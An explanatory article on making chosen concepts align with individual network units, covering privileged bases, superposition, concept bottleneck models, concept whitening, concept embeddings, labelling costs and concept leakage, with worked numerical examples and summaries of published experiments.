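# Training models so that chosen concepts align with basis directions

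## Units, directions and what it means for a concept to be aligned

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and each entry in that list is a unit (also called a neuron or coordinate). It would be easier to understand what a network has computed if a single unit matched something a person can name, for example by being high when a picture contains red or when a text is a contract. Ordinary training seldom produces such units, so researchers have devised training methods that aim for them directly. They pick a concept, meaning a property that a person can name and recognise in an input, and a unit or fixed block of units, then train the network so that the two match. "Alignment" here means that match, not the alignment of AI systems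 with human aims. If the match holds, a person can watch for a concept by reading one number, and can try to remove the concept by setting that number to zero.

A layer with n units maps each input to a point in an n-dimensional activation space. A basis direction is the direction along which one unit's activation changes while the others stay fixed. In two dimensions, the basis directions are the horizontal and vertical axes. Aligning a concept with a unit means making the layer represent that concept along the unit's axis.

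### Turning a layer by 45 degrees

A network that sorts street objects might have a layer with two units. Unit 1 outputs 1 if the object is red, unit 2 outputs 1 if it is round, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The next layer computes a stop-sign score by subtracting unit 2 from twice unit 1, because a stop sign is red and has corners.

Now rotate every activation anticlockwise by 45 degrees. The new unit 1 equals (red − round)/√2 and the new unit 2 equals (red + round)/√2. Rotate the next layer's weights by the same angle, from (2, −1) to (2.12, 0.71), and compare:

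| Object | Units before rotation | Units after rotation | Score, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, not round | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 |
| Round, not red | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1 |
| Red and round | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same score in every row, and no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish them. But the rotated network has no unit for red. Its unit 1 is 0 for both a red ball and a grey box. The network now represents redness along a diagonal, so multiplying both rotated units by 0.71 and adding the results recovers it exactly.

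*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix M, not just a rotation, and multiply the following weights by M⁻¹ without changing the model's output. So where the operations on both sides of a layer are linear (weighted sums and nothing else), training for the right output does not favour a version whose concepts align with basis directions. Such a layer has no privileged basis. Examples include word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for words, and the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its result.

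Most networks also contain activation functions that act on each unit separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Adding ReLU between the two layers of the example doesn't change the unrotated network's output, since none of its values is negative. In the rotated network, the activations for a grey ball change from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), and its stop-sign score rises from −1 to 0.5. Rotation now affects the output because ReLU treats the axes differently from other directions. Axes singled out in this way are called a privileged basis. According to Elhage and colleagues, a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units, but often they still don't.

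Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalized this intuition as a theorem in *Contravariance Theory*. Suppose the activations of two ReLU networks match up to a linear map at two successive layers. Each unit has a kink where its input crosses zero, and a one-to-one linear map cannot remove that kink. If the data cross that point and the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight, the unit must correspond to a single unit in the other network, up to rescaling. Harder tasks, meaning those that need more such kinks, require a larger share of units to match. The theorem explains why axes can be more than an arbitrary convention, but it gives no reason to expect that a person could name what the axes represent.

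### What the experiments found

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the effect of rotation on AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they trained to recognise scenes. For each of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5 percent and compared them with regions people had labelled for 1,197 visual concepts. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap divided by the combined area exceeded 0.04. When they applied a random rotation to the layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. The layer's power to discriminate between scenes stayed exactly the same, because the next stage could undo the rotation. If nameable concepts lay in most directions, the rotated basis would have matched about as many of them as the original. The threshold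 is lenient, though Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks was stable under other thresholds. The score also measures only whether a unit responds in the right places.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the activation function makes the axes special by applying it along a rotated set of directions instead of along the units. The networks were autoencoders, which compress an image through a narrow layer and rebuild it, trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Their activation function was a version of tanh, which squashes values into the range from −1 to 1. To see where activations gathered, Bird swept a cone around each plane spanned by two of the rotated directions and measured the share of activations inside it.

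After training, the activations aligned with the activation function's rotated axes. The counts rose and fell in step with those directions but not with the ordinary unit axes, and they showed no such pattern before training. Bird had also removed the other likely causes by training the networks using plain gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, and by leaving out any activation function before the measured layer in the main test.

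Activations do not always gather along an axis. When Bird used one more direction than there were dimensions, spaced evenly, activations in the smaller networks gathered between the directions. Clustering on an axis also does not show that the axis represents a concept. Bird did find a few units that seemed interpretable, such as one that was negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs and horses, which might detect sky and water against woodland. But these examples were hand-picked and interpreted subjectively, and other units showed no comparable pattern. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), compared ordinary tanh with a version that shrinks the whole activation vector by an amount that depends on its length and keeps its direction. The two functions are identical along the axes. With the direction-preserving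 version, the axis-organised clusters largely disappeared and the activations stayed spread out.

In a large language model, each transformer feed-forward block (MLP) has both kinds of basis a single step apart. The block applies an elementwise function to a long list of units, then multiplies the result by a matrix and adds it to the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that would account for subject-verb agreement. The set was about 100 times smaller before the matrix multiplication than after it, which they attribute to the privileged basis. With a better method for scoring each unit's contribution, about 200 units accounted for the behavior almost fully.

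The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, can also single out axes. Some coordinates in the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, although the stream should have no preferred basis. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out layer normalisation as the cause, made a strong case against numerical rounding, and suspected Adam, the standard optimiser. Adam scales each weight's update by that weight's gradient history, so its path depends on the coordinates used for the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient directly, so it takes the same path however the coordinates are rotated.

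Two groups then tried replacing Adam with SGD. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with each optimiser and measured excess kurtosis, a statistic that is near 0 for bell-shaped values and large when a few coordinates dominate. It passed 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with SGD. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, saw the same contrast in GPT-2 models, where ordinary kurtosis (3 for a bell curve) was 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD. Their SGD model was also the worst at predicting text, so the optimiser alone may not explain the difference. Caples and Neuhaus avoided this problem by training until the losses were equal, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps.

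Unusually large activations in certain coordinates don't mean that concepts align with those coordinates. The same coordinates are large whatever the input, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that these coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature. When they made Adam keep its statistics in rotated coordinates, the outliers disappeared and the model performed as well as before.

### Three concepts, two units

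A privileged basis makes features somewhat more likely to align with axes. Superposition reduces this tendency because a network can store more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap.

Suppose two units have to hold three features, each of which is usually absent. Space the features evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

- Feature 1 points along (1, 0).
- Feature 2 points along (−0.5, 0.87).
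- Feature 3 points along (−0.5, −0.87).

The overlap between any two directions is their dot product, which equals the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the three results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are interference, which ReLU sets to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers each of the two at half its original strength.

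The value of this trade-off depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is present in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one appears in about 13.5 percent of inputs and two or more in only 0.7 percent, so the network can represent the third feature with little interference.

A linear network gets no such bargain. In the analysis by Elhage and colleagues, its loss, for equally important features, behaves like the sum of two penalties:

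Σᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i. The left-hand sum penalises features left out, and the right-hand sum penalises overlap. Three unit-length directions at 120 degrees incur an overlap penalty of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, while storing two features at right angles and dropping the third incurs a penalty of 1. ReLU changes this calculation because negative interference from a lone feature adds no penalty. Elhage and colleagues found that small trained networks stored common features at right angles, and used opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons as features became rarer.

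Up to m features can lie at right angles in m dimensions, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes for the same toy model, but with more than m, some must overlap. In the triangle, unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 to two of them. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one. No rotation of the triangle makes both units monosemantic. A training method that reserves a unit for one concept therefore gives up capacity that several features could have shared, and it has to keep other features from using that unit.

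### Four tests of alignment

It is easy to show that a unit goes up when a concept is present, and easy to read too much into it. Four tests separate the possible claims:

- Detection: the unit's value predicts whether the concept is present.
- Purity: the unit carries information about its concept and nothing else.
- Completeness: the layer does not also store the concept elsewhere.
- Causal effect: changing the unit changes the output as changing the concept should.

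Suppose a layer in the street objects example has two units, A and B. Unit B equals 1 for red objects and 0 for others. Unit A has the same value, plus 0.5 if the object is round. The next layer multiplies B by 2 and A by 0. Unit A passes the detection test because red objects give 1 or 1.5 and others give 0 or 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them without error. It fails purity because its value also depends on whether the object is round, and it fails completeness because B also encodes redness. It fails the causal test because setting A to zero does not change the output. A would therefore work as a red detector, but deleting it would not make the network ignore red.

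Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) point out in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* that, in an ordinary network, a unit that activates for a concept may not hold all, or even most, of the network's information about that concept.

If most red things in the data are also round, even a flawless red unit will help to predict roundness. A fair test of purity is therefore whether the unit predicts roundness better than the label "red" does. Purity also depends on which concepts are on the list. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) gives an example from a task with inputs x and y. If the relevant features are the signs of x and y, a unit that computes ReLU(x) is monosemantic and one that computes ReLU(x + y) is polysemantic. Rotating the input coordinates reverses this reading of the same weights.

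### Choosing a concept, and choosing where it goes

Ordinary training can produce some nameable units, even without labels. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule, and did not label the inputs by cluster. In the ReLU version, about 16 percent of the active units had weights that pointed to a single cluster. For about two-thirds of these units, more than half of the total squared activation came from that cluster. A gated activation function, in which one weighted sum multiplies another, raised these two proportions to 44 and 96 percent. This is good evidence that units specific to one cluster can arise in a small network without being trained for. But the researchers did not choose which unit would respond to which cluster, and a cluster in synthetic data is very different from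 a concept such as "legal text".

The alternative is to specify the concepts first. A concept bottleneck, for instance, trains one unit on the labels for each concept and makes its prediction from those units. Chen and colleagues instead decorrelate a layer's units and give them equal variance. Any rotation preserves these properties, so their method can then search for the rotation that puts examples of a concept such as "airplane" as far as possible along that concept's axis. Some outside information of this kind is hard to avoid, because without supervision or further assumptions, data alone provably cannot distinguish separate factors from a rotated mixture of them. Both methods require someone to know in advance which concepts matter and to find examples of them.

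A single unit, a block of units or a direction can represent a concept. A single unit suits a concept that is either present or absent, or that varies along one scale. A block, such as units 1 to 16, suits a concept that varies in several ways. For example, "animal" might need several numbers to distinguish dogs from herons. The network can mix those numbers freely within the block, since the concept corresponds to the whole block, and setting the whole block to zero removes the concept. A learned direction is a weighted combination of units, like the diagonal that held redness after the rotation. It can represent a concept as purely as a single unit can. But researchers have to find a learned direction, and may have to find it again if further training moves it, whereas they know which unit they assigned to a concept before training starts, though this doesn't guarantee that the concept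 will stay there.

### Looking for concepts afterwards

Instead of imposing a match, post-hoc methods search a trained model for concepts without changing it. The simplest is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations for inputs with and without the concept, then fits a classifier that multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds up the results. The fitted weights define a direction. On the rotated street-object layer, a probe for red could recover the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The probe's accuracy shows little more than that the concept can be detected. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that probes find correlations without establishing that the model uses them. Chen and colleagues show that the geometry can also mislead, because the directions from the origin to two unrelated concepts can be nearly the same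 if a layer's activations all lie far from the origin or form an elongated cloud.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They are small networks trained on the activations x of a larger one, and Arora and colleagues write the encoding step as

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, the b terms are learned offsets, and g is a function such as ReLU. The list f is usually much longer than x. A second matrix rebuilds x from f, and training rewards accurate rebuilding while keeping most entries of f at zero. Because f can have more entries than the layer has units, the method suits superposition: with three entries, it could in principle pull apart the triangle of features. People then inspect the inputs that activate each entry and try to name it.

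The autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, which leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. One concept may split across several entries, or a narrow entry may take over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. The entries also belong to the autoencoder, a separate network that only approximates the model under study. Gao and colleagues use this last point to distinguish the two approaches. They count interpretability as built in only if the interpretable parts lie on the model's own path from input to output, so that modifying them directly changes its output.

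## Giving each labelled concept its own unit

The most direct way to match a concept with a unit is to train the unit to predict the concept's label. If people have marked which photographs show something red, a unit can learn to output a high value for those and a low value for the rest. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built image classifiers whose final prediction depends only on a layer of such units. Researchers had used the same design, predicting concepts first and then the final label from them, about a decade earlier to recognise faces and animals, but neural networks trained to predict the final label directly had since become more accurate.

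### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first part, g, is usually a deep network. It turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into k numbers, one for each named concept. The second part, f, is a small network or a single linear layer that turns those k numbers into a prediction of the label y, such as the severity of arthritis:

ŷ = f(ĉ), where ĉ = g(x)

A researcher can convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to k units, one per concept, and adding a loss that compares unit j with the label for concept j. Each training example therefore needs k concept labels as well as a final label. After training, the model needs only the input, since it predicts the concepts itself.

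Training has to reduce two errors: the task loss L_Y, which measures how wrong the final prediction is, and the concept loss L_C, which measures how wrong each concept unit is. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing so:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict y from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use, and f then receives g's imperfect predictions.
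- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can learn to give less weight to a concept that g predicts badly.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), where cⱼ is the label for concept j.

The number λ sets how much weight the concept labels get in training. At λ = 0 nothing ties a unit to its concept, and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows, the result approaches that of sequential training. Only joint training lets errors in the final prediction change the concept units. This can improve accuracy, but it can also cause the units to depart from their labels and encode other useful information, a problem known as leakage.

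### A worked correction

Suppose a stop-sign classifier has three concept units, each of which outputs a probability: red, eight-sided and lettered. Its linear output layer computes

score = 2 × red + 3 × eight-sided + 1 × lettered − 4

and a sigmoid function converts the score into a probability. For a photograph of a stop sign with snow along its edges, the units output 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The score is 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.8 − 4 = −0.8, which gives a probability of 31 percent, so the model rejects the sign.

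A person who can see that the sign has eight sides sets the second unit to 1. The other two units keep their values, and only the output layer runs again. The score is now 1.8 + 3 + 0.8 − 4 = 1.6, the probability rises to 83 percent, and the model accepts the sign.

The same photograph shows what λ does in joint training. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. Before the correction, the task loss is 1.17 and the three concept losses add up to 1.94, with 1.61 of that from the eight-sided unit. With λ = 1, the concept losses make up most of the total. With λ = 0.01 they add only 0.02, so training may leave the eight-sided unit wrong if the model can get the final answer right some other way.

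### Accuracy on X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first has 36,369 knee X-rays, which the model grades for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake, for X-rays and the share of wrong answers for birds.

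| Training | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird attribute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

On X-rays the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. On birds the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The concept errors in the last row come from linear probes of a network trained without concept labels. The probes predicted the concepts clearly less well than the bottleneck units did on both datasets, so the concepts were easier to read from a network trained with the labels than to find afterwards in one trained without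 them.

The bird attribute figures need some caution because Koh and colleagues replaced the noisy original labels with the majority label for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as having black wings, even in a photograph that did not show them. A unit could therefore score well by responding to crows in general instead of to black wings. The X-ray labels don't have this problem, because radiologists graded each image.

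Koh and colleagues also tested the models on birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared in the same kind of place during training, but the places were shuffled at test time. The ordinary network misclassified 63 percent of the birds and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 percent. Species that share an attribute appeared against different backgrounds, so the background was a poorer clue to the attribute than to the species. The bottleneck models' advantage depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use, and Koh and colleagues did not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to provide it.

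### Correcting concepts at test time

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert correcting the model by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. On X-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. They had to correct several groups to get a large gain, partly because they chose the groups in random order.

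In the sequential and joint bird models, the output layer takes each concept's raw score as input, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite raw score, so there is no obvious value to enter when correcting a concept. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the unit's training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they trained a joint model whose output layer took the probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the species error before any correction rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent.

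In a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error. The units' outputs had drifted from the labels, and the rest of the network had learned to use those outputs. Correcting all ten concepts helped the independent model most, because its second part had learned from true values, but without corrections it did slightly worse than the others. Corrections also helped less when f was a linear layer than when it was a three-layer network, although both had been similarly accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. These results show that a unit can pass the detection test without having the right causal effect.

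The concept units also have to lie on the path to the output. Koh and colleagues trained a network to predict the species directly from the image and the concepts on a side branch. It had the lowest species error of the models they compared, 16.2 percent, but changing its concept predictions did not change its species prediction.

These simulated corrections are optimistic, especially for birds, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake. The corrected attributes are also majority labels for the species, so supplying them reveals information about the answer. Koh and colleagues limited this by correcting only attributes visible in the photograph.

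Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested corrections with people. Across two studies, 705 participants either sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent or tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each model used only six concepts, to keep the display manageable. Participants classified ten items either unaided, with the model's answer, with its answer and concepts, or with its answer and concepts they could change. The model was wrong about two of the items.

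On the emails, people were right 76 percent of the time when unaided, 81 percent with the model's answer alone, and 83 percent with the concepts, whether or not they could change them. The three kinds of help did not differ significantly overall. But on emails that the model had misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, against 55 percent for those who saw only the answer, so the concepts helped people notice some of the model's mistakes. People who could change concepts mainly changed ones that the model had detected incorrectly.

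Across the two studies, Bogani and colleagues found that concept bottlenecks helped people more than the model's answer alone did, but only if people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts, and actively used the controls. The last condition is hard to interpret because people chose whether to interact, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

### Whitening a layer and turning its axes

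A strict bottleneck has no units for information outside its list of concepts. Concept whitening (Chen et al.) keeps the layer at its full width d and assigns concepts to only k of its axes. It replaces batch normalisation, a standard step in image networks that rescales each unit to mean 0 and variance 1.

Let z be the layer's activations for one input, μ their average over the data, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together. Whitening computes

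ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

After this step, the units are uncorrelated as well as rescaled. Any rotation Q preserves both properties, because (QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Write qⱼ for column j of Q, and Xⱼ for a set of nⱼ examples of concept j. Chen and colleagues look for the Q that solves

maximise Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σ_{x in Xⱼ} qⱼᵀψ(z(x)), subject to QᵀQ = I

Each term in the sum is the average activation of one concept's examples along that concept's axis. The constraint keeps the axes at unit length and at right angles to each other. The layer outputs Qᵀψ(z), so the activation along axis qⱼ becomes the value of unit j.

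The axes must be at right angles, so they can't all point straight at their concepts when those concepts tend to occur together. Suppose a whitened layer has two units, and the average airplane and sky examples are vectors of length 1 at 0 and 60 degrees. The best solution puts the airplane axis at −15 degrees and the sky axis at 75 degrees. The average airplane then scores 0.97 on its own axis and 0.26 on the sky axis. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for such pairs, and suggest giving related concepts a shared block of axes instead.

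Training alternates between two kinds of update. Most updates change the network's ordinary weights on the main task and leave Q fixed. After every 20 batches, the method feeds in examples of the concepts and updates Q alone, using a formula that keeps its columns at right angles. The concept examples can come from a different dataset than the main task's. Chen and colleagues used cropped pictures of objects from one collection to assign concepts to axes in networks that classified scenes from another, so nobody had to label the scenes for concepts.

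In this arrangement, the concept examples rotate the axes but don't directly train the earlier layers to compute the concept, so an axis can match its label only as well as its layer can represent the concept. When Chen and colleagues whitened the second layer of an 18-layer network, the images that scored highest on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects against blue backgrounds. When they whitened the 16th layer, the highest-scoring images showed airplanes.

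Chen and colleagues measured what they call purity using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a random image of a concept scores higher on its axis than a random image of one of the other 79 concepts in their collection. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Concept | Layer 2 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

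These scores were generally higher than those of directions found by post-hoc methods or of the best single unit in an ordinary network, but they mainly measure how well an axis detects its concept. An axis could rank every airplane above every other image and still carry information about how the other images differ. Whitening doesn't rule this out, because it removes only linear correlation, and two uncorrelated units can still have a strong nonlinear relationship.

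Chen and colleagues also compared whole activation vectors, dividing the average similarity between images of different concepts by the average similarity between images of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with whitening. Adding a loss to the ordinary network that trained individual units on the concept labels reduced the ratio only to 0.85, so units can learn their labels while the layer as a whole still represents different concepts in nearly the same direction.

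Whitening had little effect on the main task, classifying images into 365 kinds of scene. After one extra pass through the data, accuracy changed from 54.5 to 53.9 percent in the 18-layer network and from 54.7 to 54.9 percent in a 50-layer one. Two other architectures changed by 0.3 points or less. To see whether the network used the axes, Chen and colleagues shuffled the values on one axis between images. Shuffling the "airplane" axis substantially increased the loss on images of airfields but hardly changed it on images of bedrooms. These tests involved few concepts at a time, at most nine in the accuracy experiments.

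### Giving each concept a vector

A short list of concepts may not contain enough information for the task. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, too few to distinguish 256 classes. One solution is to add unlabelled units beside the concept units. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found that this improved accuracy, but that correcting the concept values then had little effect, presumably because the output could rely on the unlabelled units. They proposed replacing each concept's single number with a vector.

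For each concept i, their network computes two vectors of m numbers from the input. One, cᵢ⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, cᵢ⁻, represents it as absent. A scoring layer reads both vectors and predicts the probability pᵢ that the concept is present. The network then mixes them:

cᵢ = pᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻

A linear output layer receives the mixed vectors of all k concepts, k × m numbers in total. The loss is again the task loss plus a weighted concept loss, which compares each pᵢ with its label.

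To correct a concept, a person changes pᵢ. Suppose cᵢ⁺ is (2, 1), cᵢ⁻ is (−1, 0), and the network predicts pᵢ = 0.1. The mixed vector is (−0.7, 0.1). If the person sets pᵢ to 1, it becomes (2, 1). During training, the method randomly replaces each pᵢ with its true label a quarter of the time, so that the output layer learns to respond to corrections.

Models with a vector for each concept predicted concepts about as accurately as models with one number per concept, but their task accuracy was up to 45 percentage points higher on a synthetic task designed around vectors. On celebrity faces, with six concepts and 256 classes, their task accuracy was 5 points higher than that of a network trained without concepts. Corrections also worked much better than in models with unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left concept whitening out of this comparison because it offers no clear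 way to make corrections.

The drawback is that the alignment is looser, since each concept now matches a fixed block of m units instead of a single unit. The probability pᵢ is still one readable number, but the output layer also depends on cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻, which vary with the input. Two photographs with identical probabilities for every concept can therefore receive different predictions, which can't happen in a bottleneck that passes on only the probabilities.

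The experiments suggest that the vectors carry extra information. The vectors for "has white wings" lay close together for birds of the same species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a model on 28 of the 112 bird attributes, then used its vectors to predict the other 84. Accuracy was 94.3 percent, compared with 91.8 percent for a model with unlabelled units. They took this as a sign that the representations were interpretable. Under the purity test, the same result counts against the model, because the vector for one attribute should not reveal others. However, some of the accuracy must come from attributes that occur together in real birds and from attributes that are usually absent.

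The vectors also made the model more tolerant of mistaken corrections, so a few of them did little damage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because even the wrong vector carries information useful for the task. But this means that setting a concept to "absent" may not remove everything its block contributes to the answer.

### The cost of concept labels

Choosing and labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work. The bird dataset alone needs about 1.3 million labels, one for every attribute of every photograph. To avoid this work, many researchers now ask a language model to list concepts based on the class names. They then use a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, to estimate which concepts each image shows. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) warn that such lists can be incomplete, or reflect the meaning of the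 class names more than what the images show.

In some of these models, the choice of concepts hardly affects accuracy. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe designs that compute concept scores as W_c h, where h is an image's representation in a pretrained network, and class scores as W_f W_c h. The product W_f W_c is itself a single matrix. If there are enough concepts for W_c to preserve the information in h, W_f can undo W_c, and the model becomes an ordinary linear classifier. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, or with terms from Roman law, accuracy on 100 classes of images was still above 85 percent.

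Tapli and colleagues fix this by placing a ReLU between two linear layers in the part that computes the concepts, so that the matrices can no longer be combined into one and the choice of concepts affects accuracy. They also propose checking a list of concepts before training. They turn each image's concept scores into proportions and calculate the entropy, which is low when only a few concepts respond strongly. This can reveal that a list is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that each unit detects the concept it is named after.

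Cagliyan and colleagues do not use a predefined list of concepts. A vision-language model writes several captions for each image, software removes the class names, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. The researchers then extract the phrases that most affected the classifier's decision. These phrases are readable, but the method does not give each concept a fixed unit.

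Even if the list of concepts is sound, a model may apply it inaccurately. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) had three vision-language models label images with the same concepts that people had used, then compared the labels. They measured precision, the share of positive labels that were right, and recall, the share of true cases that the model found. On birds, Grounding DINO reached 97 percent precision and 90 percent recall. On celebrity faces, the best model, LLaVA, reached 69 percent precision and 67 percent recall. On computer-generated pictures of simple coloured shapes, CLIP reached only 32 and 30 percent, perhaps because such pictures were unlike its training data. These models are small by 2026 standards, and Debole and colleagues thought larger ones might do better, at a higher cost.

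In a follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) combined a pretrained network's representations with a few human labels. People labelled the concepts in 340 images. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then estimated whether each concept was present in a new image, based on labelled images with similar representations. The method also estimated how uncertain each prediction was, which helped to choose the concepts to label next.

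The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, first for the concepts and then for the final classes. The concept scores average the F1 scores for "present" and "absent", so a unit that always outputs "absent" for a concept found in 20 percent of images would still score about 0.44.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, all training images | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.68 |
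| People, 340 images | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.65 |
| CLIP | 0.57 / 0.96 | 0.58 / 0.99 | 0.48 / 0.67 | 0.42 / 0.51 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.98 | 0.79 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.43 |
| People, 340 images, with CLIP's representations | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.98 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

Accuracy on the final label is a poor measure of how well a model's concept units predict their concepts. On birds, the model trained on CLIP's labels identified species almost as well as the one trained entirely on human labels, but its concept units did little better than always predicting "absent". On faces, the model trained on CLIP's labels predicted the final label better than the one trained on human labels, even though its concept predictions were much worse.

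A small number of human labels made a large difference. With 340 labelled images, the combined method had better concept scores than either kind of machine labelling on all four datasets. For the shapes dataset, those images were 0.7 percent of the training data. Some of the combined method's scores (bottom row) also match or beat those from full human labelling, but the two methods were tested with different image networks, so this doesn't show that 340 labels are as good as a complete set.

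## Why a labelled unit can carry more than its concept

A concept label is either yes or no, but a concept unit outputs a number that can take many values. The concept loss doesn't fully determine this number, so a network can use the remaining freedom to store other information. This is called leakage, and because of it a unit can pass the detection test but fail the purity test.

### How 0.91 and 0.97 can mean different things

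Suppose a bottleneck has one concept unit, "red", and the model has to tell stop signs from red balls, which are equally common. Every object is red, so the true value of the concept is always 1 and doesn't help. If the unit outputs 0.97 for everything, the output layer can't do better than 50% accuracy.

Now suppose the unit outputs 0.97 for stop signs and 0.91 for balls. Both values round to "present", so its concept accuracy is still 100 percent. But the output layer can now compute

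score = 100 × (red − 0.94)

The score is 3 for a stop sign and −3 for a ball. A sigmoid turns these into stop-sign probabilities of 95 and 5 percent, so the model classifies every object correctly.

| Average loss | 0.97 for both | 0.97 and 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.030 | 0.062 |
| Task loss | 0.693 | 0.049 |

The leak lowers the task loss by 0.645 and raises the concept loss by 0.032, so in joint training it reduces the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 20. Even then, the network could halve the gap between the two values and double the output weight, which would give the same scores with a lower concept loss.

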